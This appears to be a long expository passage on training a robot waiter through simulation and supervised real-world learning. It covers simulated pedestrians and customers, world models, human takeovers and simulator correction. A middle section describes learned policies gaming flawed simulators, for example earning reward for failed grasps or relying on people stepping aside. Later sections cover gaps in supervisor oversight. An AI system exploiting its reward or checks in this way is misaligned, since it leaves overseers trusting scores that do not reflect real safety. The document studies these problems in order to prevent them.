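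Scripts let designers repeat an encounter exactly. *Ratatouille* (2025) notes that real people would respond differently to the last robot in a test than to the first. It also describes making some simulated people aggressive, by greatly reducing the distance they tried to keep, to represent people looking at their phones or deliberately challenging the robot.

The alternatives are to replay recordings of real people or to train a program on recordings to predict how people will move. Wang and colleagues compared all three by training one policy among recorded people, one among people simulated with a social-force model, and one among people controlled by Trajectron++, a learned predictor. The social-force and Trajectron++ people reacted to the robot. The table gives the success rates.

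| People during training | Tested among recorded people | Tested in Arena | Tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 91.4% | 81.2% | 19 of 20 |
| Learned | 90.0% | 70.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Scripted | 75.6% | 58.1% | Not tested |

In the real trials, a four-legged robot had to travel 8 to 10 metres through staged encounters without hitting an obstacle or coming within 30 centimetres of anyone. A standard planner that ignored how fast people were moving succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. The policy trained among recorded people failed once, when its speed limit of 0.5 metres per second kept it from getting out of someone's way in time.

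This is strong evidence that practice among simulated people can prepare a robot to walk past real ones. The ranking of the two learned policies is less certain, since equally good policies would differ by at least four successes about 18% of the time. One failure in 20 is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 25%, which would be intolerable in a restaurant.

Recorded people never step aside, so a robot that practises among them has to do all the avoiding. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* achieved this with scripted people by making its robot invisible to them during training. This is a sensible precaution, but the robot doesn't practise negotiating with people over who goes first. *RANGER* (2026), a paper on training robots to move among people, acknowledges that its simulated pedestrians don't fully react to the robot, which may limit what it learns about yielding and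 sharing space. For example, a robot waiter could stop to let a customer pass while the customer waits for it to go first.

It seems obvious that the most realistic people would make the best practice partners, but Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found no reliable link. They trained simulated robots with eight models of drivers on a motorway and six models of a person handing over an object. Then they checked whether common measures of realism would have picked the model that produced the best robot. They scored each pick by its regret:

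regret = (best reward − reward from the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward).

A regret of 0 means the measure picked the best model, and 1 means it picked the worst. The Fréchet distance, a widely used measure, had a regret of 1 in every handover test. No measure did well across both tasks and all settings.

Practising with unrealistic partners sometimes helped. Three driver models trained on real traffic crashed in 45% to 63% of simulated drives, yet robots that practised among them often coped well with other drivers. Drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more, and robots that practised among them performed poorly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult behaviour helps as long as it keeps some structure. A robot waiter, for example, would practise with customers more careless than any it will meet, but not with customers who zigzag at random. However,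 all the final tests also used simulated people, and in the handover each hand was only a moving point.

### Language models as customers

To let a robot practise conversation, designers can have a language model play the customer. *HODAgent* (2026) did this for a humanoid service robot, with four kinds of user: one who needs step-by-step guidance, one in a hurry, one who simply cooperates and one who wants evidence for what the robot says. These simulated users could interrupt, ask follow-up questions and end the service. A robot waiter could practise taking orders this way, including orders that change halfway through.

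Simulated customers are too easy to please, though. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in text conversations with an automated airline or shop assistant, covering 165 tasks. They had 31 language models play the same parts and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and its ratings of the assistant matched those of real people. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and changed course without objecting when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant too generously. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

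A robot waiter trained this way might never learn to handle a customer who says only "not that one" and gets cross. More varied characters help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searched automatically for programs that generate more human-like users. Judges took these simulated users for real people 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for ordinary simulated users. Training software assistants with them raised task success with live people by 23%. The improvement was in conversation, though, and neither study involved a robot that could frighten someone by moving.

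### World models

A world model is a simulator learned from recordings, usually by predicting what the robot's camera will show after each action. It doesn't need hand-written equations, so it can imitate things that physics engines handle badly, such as a crumpled napkin. But it has no built-in laws of mechanics, so objects in it can merge or disappear.

Some world models predict real results well. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, its model received the actions each policy had chosen and only had to predict their results. A robot that practises in a world model has to choose each action based on the last predicted image, so errors can compound.

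*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models in this harder way. It mostly used a conventional simulator as the reference, so its main figures measure how far the models differed from another simulation, not from reality. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, compared with 0.94 when the reference runs were repeated. The models were worse at reproducing how policies fail. They misjudged how often a policy would choose the wrong goal, or choose the right one but fail to carry it out, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, and they could barely predict the stage at which different policies would fail.

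The models also failed to predict when a policy would stop working. In one task, a robot that had to adjust a bottle always succeeded with the bottle turned to 60 degrees and always failed at 80. Four of the seven models predicted that it would do better at 80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change. A robot waiter could therefore appear in simulation to carry tall glasses as safely as short ones, even if the tall ones would fall over in practice.

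### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Training makes these errors more dangerous because it searches for policies that score well in simulation. Each score is the true score plus an error, so the highest-scoring policy is likely to be one that the simulator overrates. Suppose 10 policies are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each one's success rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring policy will look 7.7 points better than it is, on average. With 100 policies, the average gap grows to 12.5 points. Longer training tries more policies, which gives it more chances to find a flaw in the simulator.

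*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists flaws that a policy might exploit, including visual glitches, loopholes in the reward and physically impossible contacts. It concludes that a model may be good enough to rank policies over short periods and still be unsafe for training them without supervision. *DreamTrue* (2026) found one such flaw in ordinary world models, which showed failed grasps as successes. A robot waiter practising in one would earn its reward whether or not it held the glass firmly, so it would have no incentive to learn a better grip. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in predicted success rates, measured against a simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

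Policies can exploit simulated people too. Wang and colleagues trained one policy among people simulated with a social-force model, who moved out of its way, and another among recorded people, who did not. The first policy hit pedestrians in 7.6% of attempts among social-force people and 21.1% among recorded people. The second did better in both tests. The most likely explanation is that the first policy had learned to rely on people moving aside. A robot waiter with that habit would be more likely to hit a child who is looking the other way than an attentive adult.

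Wang and colleagues checked for another loophole. Their simulator treated ground that no camera had filmed as free of obstacles, so a policy could have learned to cut through walls. About 15% of the policy's route crossed unfilmed ground, compared with 11% for the person who filmed the video, so it used the loophole only slightly, if at all. When they penalised crossing unfilmed ground, the share fell slightly, but the success rate also fell, from 91.4% to 87.4%. Designers can run the same check on any assumption they know is false. Errors they don't know about show up only in another simulator or in the real world, and engineers can then use what they find to correct the original simulator.

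### Whether people can be simulated well enough

Some social roboticists doubt that this kind of practice can work. In *Toward supervised reinforcement learning with partial states for social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2017) argued that no simulator reproduced human interaction accurately enough, so robots had to learn social behaviour in the real world, under human guidance. One reason, according to Akalin and Loutfi, is that simulating a person requires modelling social norms as well as movement. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) similarly argues that, for robots that move among people, policies trained only in simulation often fail because people are unpredictable.

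Newer results show that the objection is too strong for the task of moving past people. Wang and colleagues succeeded in 19 of 20 real-world trials without modelling how people react, and *NavIsaacLab* (2026) moved a policy from a simulated crowd to real robots without further training. The objection also depends on the assumption that practice is only as useful as the simulated people are realistic, and the experiments by Jiang and colleagues are evidence against that. But these results measure arrivals, collisions and distances, so a robot could do well on all of them and still make the people it passes uneasy.

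The evidence on feelings supports the sceptics. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had five language models read conversations between a robot and 25 older adults and estimate how each person had felt. The models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 to 0.72, but their estimates of comfort correlated at −0.44 to −0.67. They tended to give the highest comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation strangest. The models had only translated transcripts, but the robot also underestimated strangeness in a small live test where it had camera images of three of the four participants. It rated the strangeness at 1.25 out of 5 on average, while the participants rated it at 3.5. If designers used such estimates as a reward, training would push the robot towards behaviour that people find strange.

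Senft and colleagues were therefore right about part of social behaviour, but a robot can practise some things in simulation before it meets people. Designers can also build people's judgements into this early training, as the robot waiter's designers did with an online survey.

### What a robot can rehearse

Stopping, avoiding collisions and staying upright are well suited to practice in simulation, because the simulator can record exactly whether the robot touched someone or fell over. Designers also don't need to know how a particular child will behave, because they can simulate children running at every plausible speed from behind every table and train the robot to cope with all of them.

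Designers can't vary embarrassment in a simulator as they can physical quantities. Suppose a robot waiter announces across the room that a customer's card has been declined. A simulator can represent the volume of the robot's voice and the distance to the next table, but nobody knows which numbers would capture how the customer feels, or over what range to vary them. Designers can forbid announcements about payment, but the robot can't learn in simulation which other remarks would embarrass people.

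Trust is difficult to simulate because it depends on how people respond to what the robot does. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used language models in place of participants in vaccination trials. After training on human data, the models could reproduce the observed outcomes without learning how the interventions changed those outcomes. Similarly, a simulated customer might show the right average level of trust in a robot waiter but not how much trust an apology restores after a spilled drink, which the robot would need in order to practise repairing trust.

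People's reactions fade over weeks as they get used to something. Simulations may miss this habituation because simulated people are least reliable over long periods. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that most studies never test whether a language model stays in character over a long interaction. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites research in which simulations of people's long-term online activity converged on an unusually positive "average person". If a simulated regular enjoys the robot's joke as much on her twentieth visit as on her first, the robot will learn to keep telling it. It is safer to train braking and steering in simulation, and to limit the robot's jokes until real regulars have heard them.

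## Supervising the robot while it learns among people

Once a robot waiter leaves the simulator, its mistakes affect real customers. Designers can reduce the harm by having a supervisor watch and correct the robot while it learns. The supervisor might be a staff member in the restaurant or an operator at a screen, and is usually not the customer the robot is serving.

The supervisor can approve each action before the robot carries it out, take over the controls when something goes wrong, or wait for the robot to ask for help. These arrangements differ most in what the robot does when the supervisor does nothing.

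| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | What happens if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts, refuses or replaces each suggested action | The robot waits or goes ahead, depending on the design |
| Takeover | Watches, and takes the controls when necessary | The robot carries on |
| Help on request | Answers when the robot asks | The robot waits if it has asked, and carries on if it hasn't |

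Approval works for actions that are slow and easy to describe, such as clearing a plate or telling a joke. It can't work for steering, because the robot adjusts its wheels many times a second. A person can correct the steering by taking over, though taking over can't undo an embarrassing remark.

### Approving each action: the SPARC study

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) is a method for teaching a robot by approval. The robot starts without a policy, and a teacher chooses its actions on a tablet. The robot learns from these choices and soon begins to suggest actions. The teacher can accept a suggestion, refuse it or choose something else. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its suggestion after a short delay.

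Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested SPARC with 75 children, mostly aged 8 to 10, at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child sat at a large touchscreen opposite a small humanoid robot and played a game about food chains, in which they had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to the right food. The robot could encourage or congratulate the child, repeat the rules, point something out, or move an animal towards its food as a hint. With so many items to point at and move, it had 655 possible actions. Its 210 inputs included each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child last touched something.

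A psychology PhD student taught the robot while it played with 25 of the children. She knew little about machine learning and did not know what the researchers expected to find. Another 25 children then played with a robot that used the resulting policy without her approval. The last 25 had a passive robot, which gave instructions at the start and no help during the game.

The program learned by storing examples. When the teacher chose an action, she also marked which parts of the game had influenced her, so the program could ignore most of the 210 inputs. It stored the situation and the action with a reward of 1 if she had chosen or accepted the action, and −1 if she had refused it. To make a suggestion, it found the most similar stored situation for each action and calculated

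expected reward = similarity × stored reward.

It then suggested the action with the highest score, provided the score exceeded a threshold. Suppose a robot waiter is deciding whether to clear a plate or offer dessert. The closest example of clearing a plate has a similarity of 0.9, but the supervisor refused it, so clearing scores −0.9. The closest example of offering dessert has a similarity of 0.7 and she accepted it, so dessert scores 0.7 and the robot suggests offering it.

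After a little over three hours of teaching, the robot behaved much like its teacher. Without her, it used only actions she had demonstrated, with similar timing relative to the child's last successful feeding, though it used some actions much more or less often than she had. Children with the supervised or unsupervised robot discovered more correct pairs of animals and food than children with the passive robot. Children with the supervised robot also kept their animals alive longer than those with the passive one. The evidence that the unsupervised robot had the same effect was inconclusive.

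But the active robots did not improve the children's test results. Senft and colleagues measured the share of missing knowledge that each child gained:

learning gain = (final score − initial score) / (maximum score − initial score).

The average was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the unsupervised one and 0.12 with the passive one, differences small enough to be due to chance. The robot had learned to copy its teacher, but the study doesn't show that copying her helped the children learn. The researchers acknowledge that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well. The teacher and another researcher also stayed in the room during the unsupervised sessions, so these sessions didn't test leaving the robot alone with a child.

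### Why the teacher's workload did not fall

The numbers of robot suggestions the teacher accepted, suggestions she refused and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant over all 25 children, although Senft and colleagues had expected her to have less to do as the robot improved. In the published log of one minute with the 23rd child, she accepted two of the robot's eight suggestions.

Her diary helps to explain this. In the third session, she cancelled every suggestion to avoid inappropriate ones. By the thirteenth, she had noticed that the robot often made good suggestions and she was "auto-skipping them". Supervising became easier for her over time, and she could even type notes on a laptop while doing it, but she still tended to refuse valid suggestions. The researchers concluded that the robot made suggestions too often, which sometimes left her too little time to judge them.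 Another teacher might have behaved differently.

Skipping suggestions may also have slowed the robot's learning. The program stored each refusal as a reason not to repeat the action in a similar situation, so a teacher who refused a good suggestion to save time taught the robot that the suggestion was bad. The robot could then keep making poor suggestions, which would give her more reason to skip them.

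A later study had the same trouble with timing. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method to train a robot coach for people learning to run five kilometres. A fitness instructor supervised the robot in a university gym for most of the 11-week study, and it then ran 28 sessions on its own with nine participants. Its mix of actions was close to the instructor's, and it behaved differently with two people who, in his view, needed different support. But it never learned when to say nothing, and produced a suggestion every time it received new data, twice a second.

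The researchers had already limited the coach to one suggestion every 10 seconds to avoid overwhelming the instructor. They raised the interval to 30 seconds before the coach ran alone. This fixed limit, rather than anything the coach had learned, kept it from talking constantly. Winkle and colleagues suspect the problem arose partly because they had not represented "do nothing" as a choice. A robot waiter would need examples of when to leave people alone, which good waiters do for most of a meal.

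The instructor had also helped write a rule-based version of the coach. He left out jokes and instructions to speed up, because a badly timed joke could spoil the session and running faster at the wrong moment could be unsafe. The learned version included both. When a supervisor stops approving every action, it would be sensible to keep requiring approval for a few actions like these.

### How takeovers become training data

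A supervisor who takes over only when necessary has fewer decisions to make. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that learns from these takeovers. An operator watches a robot arm continuously and moves it with a hand controller when it makes a mistake or is about to. Meanwhile, a program trains the next policy on all the recordings so far.

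The program sorts the recorded steps into four types: the original human demonstrations, the robot acting alone, the moments just before a takeover, and the takeover itself. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each type a different weight:

weight = desired share of training / actual share of recordings.

Liu and colleagues set the desired share for takeovers at 50%, because a takeover shows what to do where the robot is weakest. They set it at zero for the moments just before a takeover, which probably contain the mistake. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. Suppose the recordings contain the following mix.

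| Type of step | Share of recordings | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The program has to estimate when each mistake began. The operator took about 2 seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so the program discards the 15 actions before each takeover. If a robot waiter starts turning towards the wrong table and a supervisor corrects it 2 seconds later, the program discards the wrong turn and copies the correction.

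With the operator's help, the arm completed every task. The researchers then tested the policies without help on two simulated tasks and two physical ones, fitting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of learning, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical arm. The share of time under human control also fell each round. Each physical result comes from 32 trials of one trained policy. Each task had only one operator, so another operator might get different results.

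Recordings accumulate quickly, so Liu and colleagues also tested which ones to delete. Keeping only the 500 attempts with the most takeovers worked at least as well as keeping all of them, which numbered more than 3,000 in one task. But this rule could weaken a safeguard that already works. If a robot waiter brakes for children by itself, nobody takes over, so the program would delete those recordings first. Training could then weaken the braking, as happens in other cases of forgetting.

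HIL-SERL, a system from 2025, uses takeovers for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. It combines demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts, according to *Learning from Fleet Experience*. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues credit this line of work with learning difficult physical tasks quickly, but note that it trains a separate policy from scratch for each task. With reinforcement learning, the robot need not copy a clumsy correction and can find a better action if that action earns more reward.

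When a supervisor corrects a robot's mistake, the correction can make the mistake look good. Suppose a robot waiter turns towards the wrong table, a supervisor steers it to the right one, and it receives a reward of 1 ten steps later. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, a program that traces the reward back along the whole path credits the wrong turn with 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Wang and colleagues found that tracing rewards back over many steps worked less well once their robots were learning in use. They suggest this may be partly because the recordings mixed the robot's actions with people's. They switched to looking one step ahead, which values an action by how promising the next situation usually is. But if a supervisor always corrects the waiter's wrong turns, the next situation will still look promising, and the program will treat the wrong turn as a small delay.

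### Learning during a shift

Sirius updates its policy in rounds, but newer systems update theirs almost continuously. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, had a two-armed robot insert screwdriver bits, fold and hang towels, and pack a chain into a box. An operator took over with virtual-reality controls when necessary. The training program released a new policy after every five successful attempts, and the robot switched to it only between attempts. The robot learned each task in less than an hour.

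The program learned from both the robot's actions and the operator's. It labelled each stretch of movement as human or robot, and ignored stretches that mixed the two. When the robot later worked alone, the program set the label to "human" so that the policy would act more like the operator. On inserting bits, this method achieved 80% of the possible progress, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% with only the operator's actions from the session.

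In the bit task, the operator controlled the robot for 3.69% of the time, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. This figure is a poor measure of workload, because the operator had to be ready to step in at any moment. It also covers only the 41 attempts that succeeded, because the program discarded the others.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the robot needed to change its policy during the session. In a comparison version, the policy stayed fixed while the operator supervised the robot for the same length of time, and the program trained the policy afterwards with the same method. The two versions completed the bit task equally often. The one that learned live completed one or two more attempts out of 20 on each of the other tasks, which could easily be chance.

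This matters for the dispute over whether working robots should learn at all. If the same holds for a robot waiter, a restaurant could keep the robot's policy fixed during lunch, train a new one from the recordings in the afternoon and test it before dinner. Improvements would come a few hours later than with live learning, but every update would be checked before use. Live learning might still be worth the risk if conditions changed within a single shift, but these experiments did not test that.

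### Supervising a fleet

Wang and colleagues gave each method they compared four hours with their 16 robots, which produced about 60 hours of recordings. On the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea, the policy that kept learning scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for one trained only on earlier recordings and 0.73 for a method that learned by imitation. The researchers suggest that imitation did poorly partly because people correct robots inconsistently. The scoring gave half credit for a step with a small flaw or one retry, so 0.91 does not mean the robots completed 91% of the tasks perfectly. A retry matters little when making tea, but a robot waiter that has to approach a customer twice may annoy her.

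In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots that had learned only from demonstrations had an average success rate of 36.3% across five tasks. Learning from takeovers raised it to 81.0%, and further training on the robots' own successful attempts raised it to 97.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from takeovers, but the last and most valuable part needed no corrections.

Adding robots did not always make takeovers more useful. In the two phone tasks, success levelled off as the fleet grew, and in assembling a stool it eventually fell. One possible explanation in the paper is that operators could not monitor and correct so many robots well enough, although changes in the recordings may also have contributed. By a rough calculation, if one supervisor watches 16 robot waiters and each needs human control 3.69% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once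 about 12% of the time. In a restaurant the figure would probably be higher, because a busy evening causes trouble for all of them at once.

Learning without takeovers still required supervision. During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute outside the lunch break, and operators had to watch for danger, mark the results and reset the scenes.

### Asking for help

A supervisor could look after more robots if each robot asked for help when it needed it, but a robot may not ask before its first serious mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out mathematically when a learner can avoid such mistakes by asking. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. This covers a badly scalded child and might cover some social failures, since Senft and colleagues warn that a robot often cannot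 win back a person's trust.

At each step, the learner faces a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, assuming that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

regret = (mentor's product) − (learner's product).

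If the mentor would have a 0.99 probability of avoiding a catastrophe all year and the learner has a 0.95 probability, the regret is 0.04.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero, which is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory of making the average loss per step approach zero. Suppose a robot waiter's chance of scalding someone on its t-th approach is 0.01/√t. Both this chance and its average keep falling, but over 10,000 approaches we would still expect the waiter to scald about two people, and its chance of scalding nobody would be only about 14%.

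They assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. For example, suppose that situations differ only in the width of the aisle and L is 0.0001 per centimetre. If the mentor has shown the waiter what to do in an aisle 20 centimetres wider, copying that action lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. The waiter can therefore act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

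This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

Their positive result requires the learner to know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough to learn. One way to meet this condition is for the set to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which roughly means that an opponent choosing the hardest situations can force only a limited number of mistakes. The other is a finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on how varied the policies can be, together with a limit on how often any small group of situations occurs. If that limit, σ, is 0.1, situations that make up 1% of all possibilities can occur at most 10% of the time. Under either condition,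 there is an algorithm for which, as T grows,

expected regret → 0 and (expected number of questions) / T → 0.

The second part allows the questions to continue. For example, a learner that asked 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million would be on course to satisfy it. The regret bound does not cover a waiter's first week, because it applies only as the number of steps grows without limit. It also compares the learner only with its mentor, so if the mentor carries uncovered soup past running children, a waiter with no regret will do the same.

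The hardest assumption to meet in a restaurant is that the robot can tell which situations are similar. If its cameras miss a child behind a chair, the aisle looks just like the empty one it crossed safely yesterday, so the robot does not ask the mentor. The mentor must also answer in time. The robot can wait while someone decides whether it may clear a plate, but if a child is running towards it, it has to brake before anyone can answer.

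### Late and inattentive supervisors

Even a supervisor who watches constantly may react too slowly to prevent a collision. Suppose that a robot waiter with new brakes is moving at 0.8 metres per second and depends on a supervisor who takes 2 seconds to react, like the operator of Sirius. The robot takes 2.5 seconds to stop and travels 1.8 metres in that time, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres. The supervisor would therefore have to notice the danger when they were still 5.8 metres apart, whereas an automatic brake needs only about 1.5 metres. Many restaurant aisles are shorter than 5.8 metres, so the robot must still rely on the fixed limits to avoid collisions.

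Two seconds is also the reaction time of someone who is paying attention. As a robot improves, its supervisor has less to do and may look away. In the bit task, Gu and colleagues needed the operator's full attention for a session of less than an hour, but a waiter's supervisor would need to pay attention for a whole evening. Liu and colleagues recognise the strain of constant monitoring and suggest automatic error detection to reduce it. This would help with mistakes it can detect, but a supervisor who trusted it might become even slower to notice the rest.

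Late reactions affect learning as well as safety. If the supervisor takes 4 seconds instead of 2, Sirius discards only the second half of the mistake and copies the first half as normal behaviour. Designers could discard a longer stretch before each takeover, but they would lose more good actions when the supervisor reacted quickly.

### Poor corrections and silence

The correction may also be poor. People often hesitate or jerk the controls when they take over, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* excludes the beginning of each takeover from training. Its program also ignores the examples in each batch that the policy matches least well, because a few of these could distort an update. But the paper acknowledges that a poor match does not prove that the person's action was wrong. The supervisor may have done something unusual and right, such as stopping for a child in an aisle that is nearly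 always empty.

The opposite problem arises when the program treats a supervisor's inaction as approval. Sirius gives the robot's uncorrected actions a lower weight but still trains the policy to repeat them. If the robot waiter squeezes past people's chairs while its supervisor spends a minute helping a customer, those movements become examples for the policy to copy.

The running coach had a more cautious rule. If the instructor did not respond to a suggestion in time, the coach carried it out, but the program stored it with a reward of 0 instead of 1. Silence therefore let the coach act without encouraging it to repeat the action in the same situation. This would be a good rule for training a robot waiter, but it still lets the waiter do something nobody has approved. For a joke or a remark about payment, it would be safer to cancel the action when the supervisor doesn't answer. A program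 could also record when the supervisor was watching and ignore silence at all other times.

### People who are not part of the task

Few of these studies included anyone whom the robot could have injured or offended, apart from its operator.

| Work | People near the robot | What the researchers mainly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Senft and colleagues | One child at a time, with two adults in the room | Similarity to the teacher, play and test results |
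| Winkle and colleagues | One runner at a time, with the instructor | Similarity to the instructor and runners' opinions |
| Liu and colleagues | An operator | Completed tasks and takeovers |
| Gu and colleagues | An operator | Progress, completed tasks and takeovers |
| Wang and colleagues | Operators | Task scores and speed |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators | Completed tasks |

Plaut and colleagues proved theorems and did not test a robot. The tutor and coach robots shared a space with the people they served, but neither drove around among other people, and the coach's gym was closed to the public. The evidence that supervised learning can produce acceptable social behaviour therefore comes from robots that stayed in one place, and the best success rates come from robot arms handling objects.

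A supervisor focused on finishing a task may not notice what happens to other people. Suppose a robot waiter brushes a customer's shoulder but delivers the drink. If the supervisor is watching the glass, the delivery counts as a success and the training program may copy it. On another trip, the supervisor presses the emergency stop because a child has run out, and the drink never arrives. Under the rules that Gu and colleagues used, the program keeps only attempts that finish successfully, so it would discard this one and the robot would not learn from the stop that prevented an injury.

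Designers could prevent this by having the supervisor record harm separately from success. If the robot touched or frightened anyone during a delivery, that delivery would not become an example to copy, even if the drink arrived. In a busy restaurant, a second person might have to watch the room while the supervisor watches the robot. Designers should also keep the recordings of emergency stops, because they show how real children moved and where the robot was when somebody had to stop it, though they may not show the robot what to do instead.

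## Using real-world feedback to correct the simulator

Engineers can use a robot waiter's recordings from the restaurant to find where its simulator was wrong. If the robot keeps overshooting tables in the restaurant but never did in simulation, they can correct the simulator and retrain the policy in it. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), no simulator is perfect, and the difference between simulation and the real world (the reality gap) consists of many smaller gaps. The robot's brakes may be weaker than the simulator assumes, the restaurant floor more slippery and the customers less patient.

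An accurate simulator helps check policies as well as train them. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the job of verifying changes to robots is gradually shifting from human supervisors to world models.

### The correction loop

The robot first works in the restaurant under its fixed limits, with a supervisor watching, and records its commands and movements. A program then runs the same policy in the simulator, measures how much the results differ, and adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference. Engineers retrain the policy in the adjusted simulator and send it back to the restaurant, where new recordings show whether the gap has narrowed. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, write the adjustment as

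θ_new = the θ that minimises C(simulated runs with settings θ, real runs),

where θ is a list of simulator settings, such as friction, and C measures the difference between the two sets of runs.

Suppose engineers want a robot waiter to return to the kitchen at 1.5 metres per second, but have so far limited it to 1. From that speed, the simulated robot stops in 0.30 metres and the real one takes 0.40. If the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate a, its stopping distance from speed v is

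d = v² / (2a).

The simulated brakes slow the robot at 1.67 metres per second squared, but the real ones slow it at only 1.25. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the correction raises the predicted stopping distance from about 0.68 metres to 0.90.

The limits on how the robot approaches people must change too. If it has to stop half a metre short of a person standing in the corridor, it must start braking 1.40 metres away instead of 1.18. If it can't detect people that early, it must drive at no more than 1.3 metres per second, the speed from which its real brakes stop it in 0.68 metres. The safety filter's k, which has to match the brakes, must also fall from 1 per second to at most 0.83 per second. Engineers should tighten these limits before they retrain anything, because the robot is already overshooting.

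Stopping distances are easy to compare because every test starts the same way. Longer runs are harder to compare, since a tiny difference at the start can soon send a simulated walking robot along a different path. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the order of events and compare how often each sensor reading and command occurs. They sort the real and simulated values and average the differences between matching pairs. For example, if three real stops took 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42 metres and three simulated ones took 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, the difference is 0.10 metres. This method would suit a restaurant, where no two evenings are the same, but it couldn't distinguish customers who lean back before the robot stops from customers who lean back afterwards.

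### Fitting physical parameters

The simplest correction keeps the simulator's equations and changes a number in them, such as the braking rate. It needs little data, and a mechanic can check the result by measuring the brakes. But the engineers have to choose the right number to change. The extra 10 centimetres might instead come from a computer that takes 0.1 seconds longer than expected to apply perfectly good brakes. The stopping distance would then be

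d = (v × delay) + v² / (2a).

| Speed | Original simulator | Corrected for weak brakes | Corrected for a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 7.5 cm | 10 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 30 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 67.5 cm | 90 cm | 82.5 cm |

Weak brakes and a braking delay both fit every test at 1 metre per second, however many the engineers run. If the brakes are weak but the engineers add a delay to the simulator, it will underestimate the stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second by 7.5 centimetres. A few tests at another speed would reveal the mistake.

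Sometimes none of the parameters being adjusted represents the cause of the simulator's error. Dao and Fern added a virtual spring to one leg joint of a simulated four-legged robot, then tried to reproduce its effect by changing only the joint's friction and its resistance to acceleration. The fitting program never found useful values, and policies trained in the adjusted simulator followed speed commands far less accurately than the policy they started from.

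### Estimating a range of parameters

When several explanations fit, engineers can have the policy practise with all of them. Domain randomisation already varies the simulator's settings, and recordings can help to choose the range. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced a method for this called SimOpt. It describes the settings by a probability distribution, p, and looks for a new distribution that minimises

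the average difference between simulated and real runs, subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε.

KL measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and ε limits that distance in each round. The limit is necessary because the recordings come from a policy trained under the old distribution, and that policy may behave unpredictably under very different settings.

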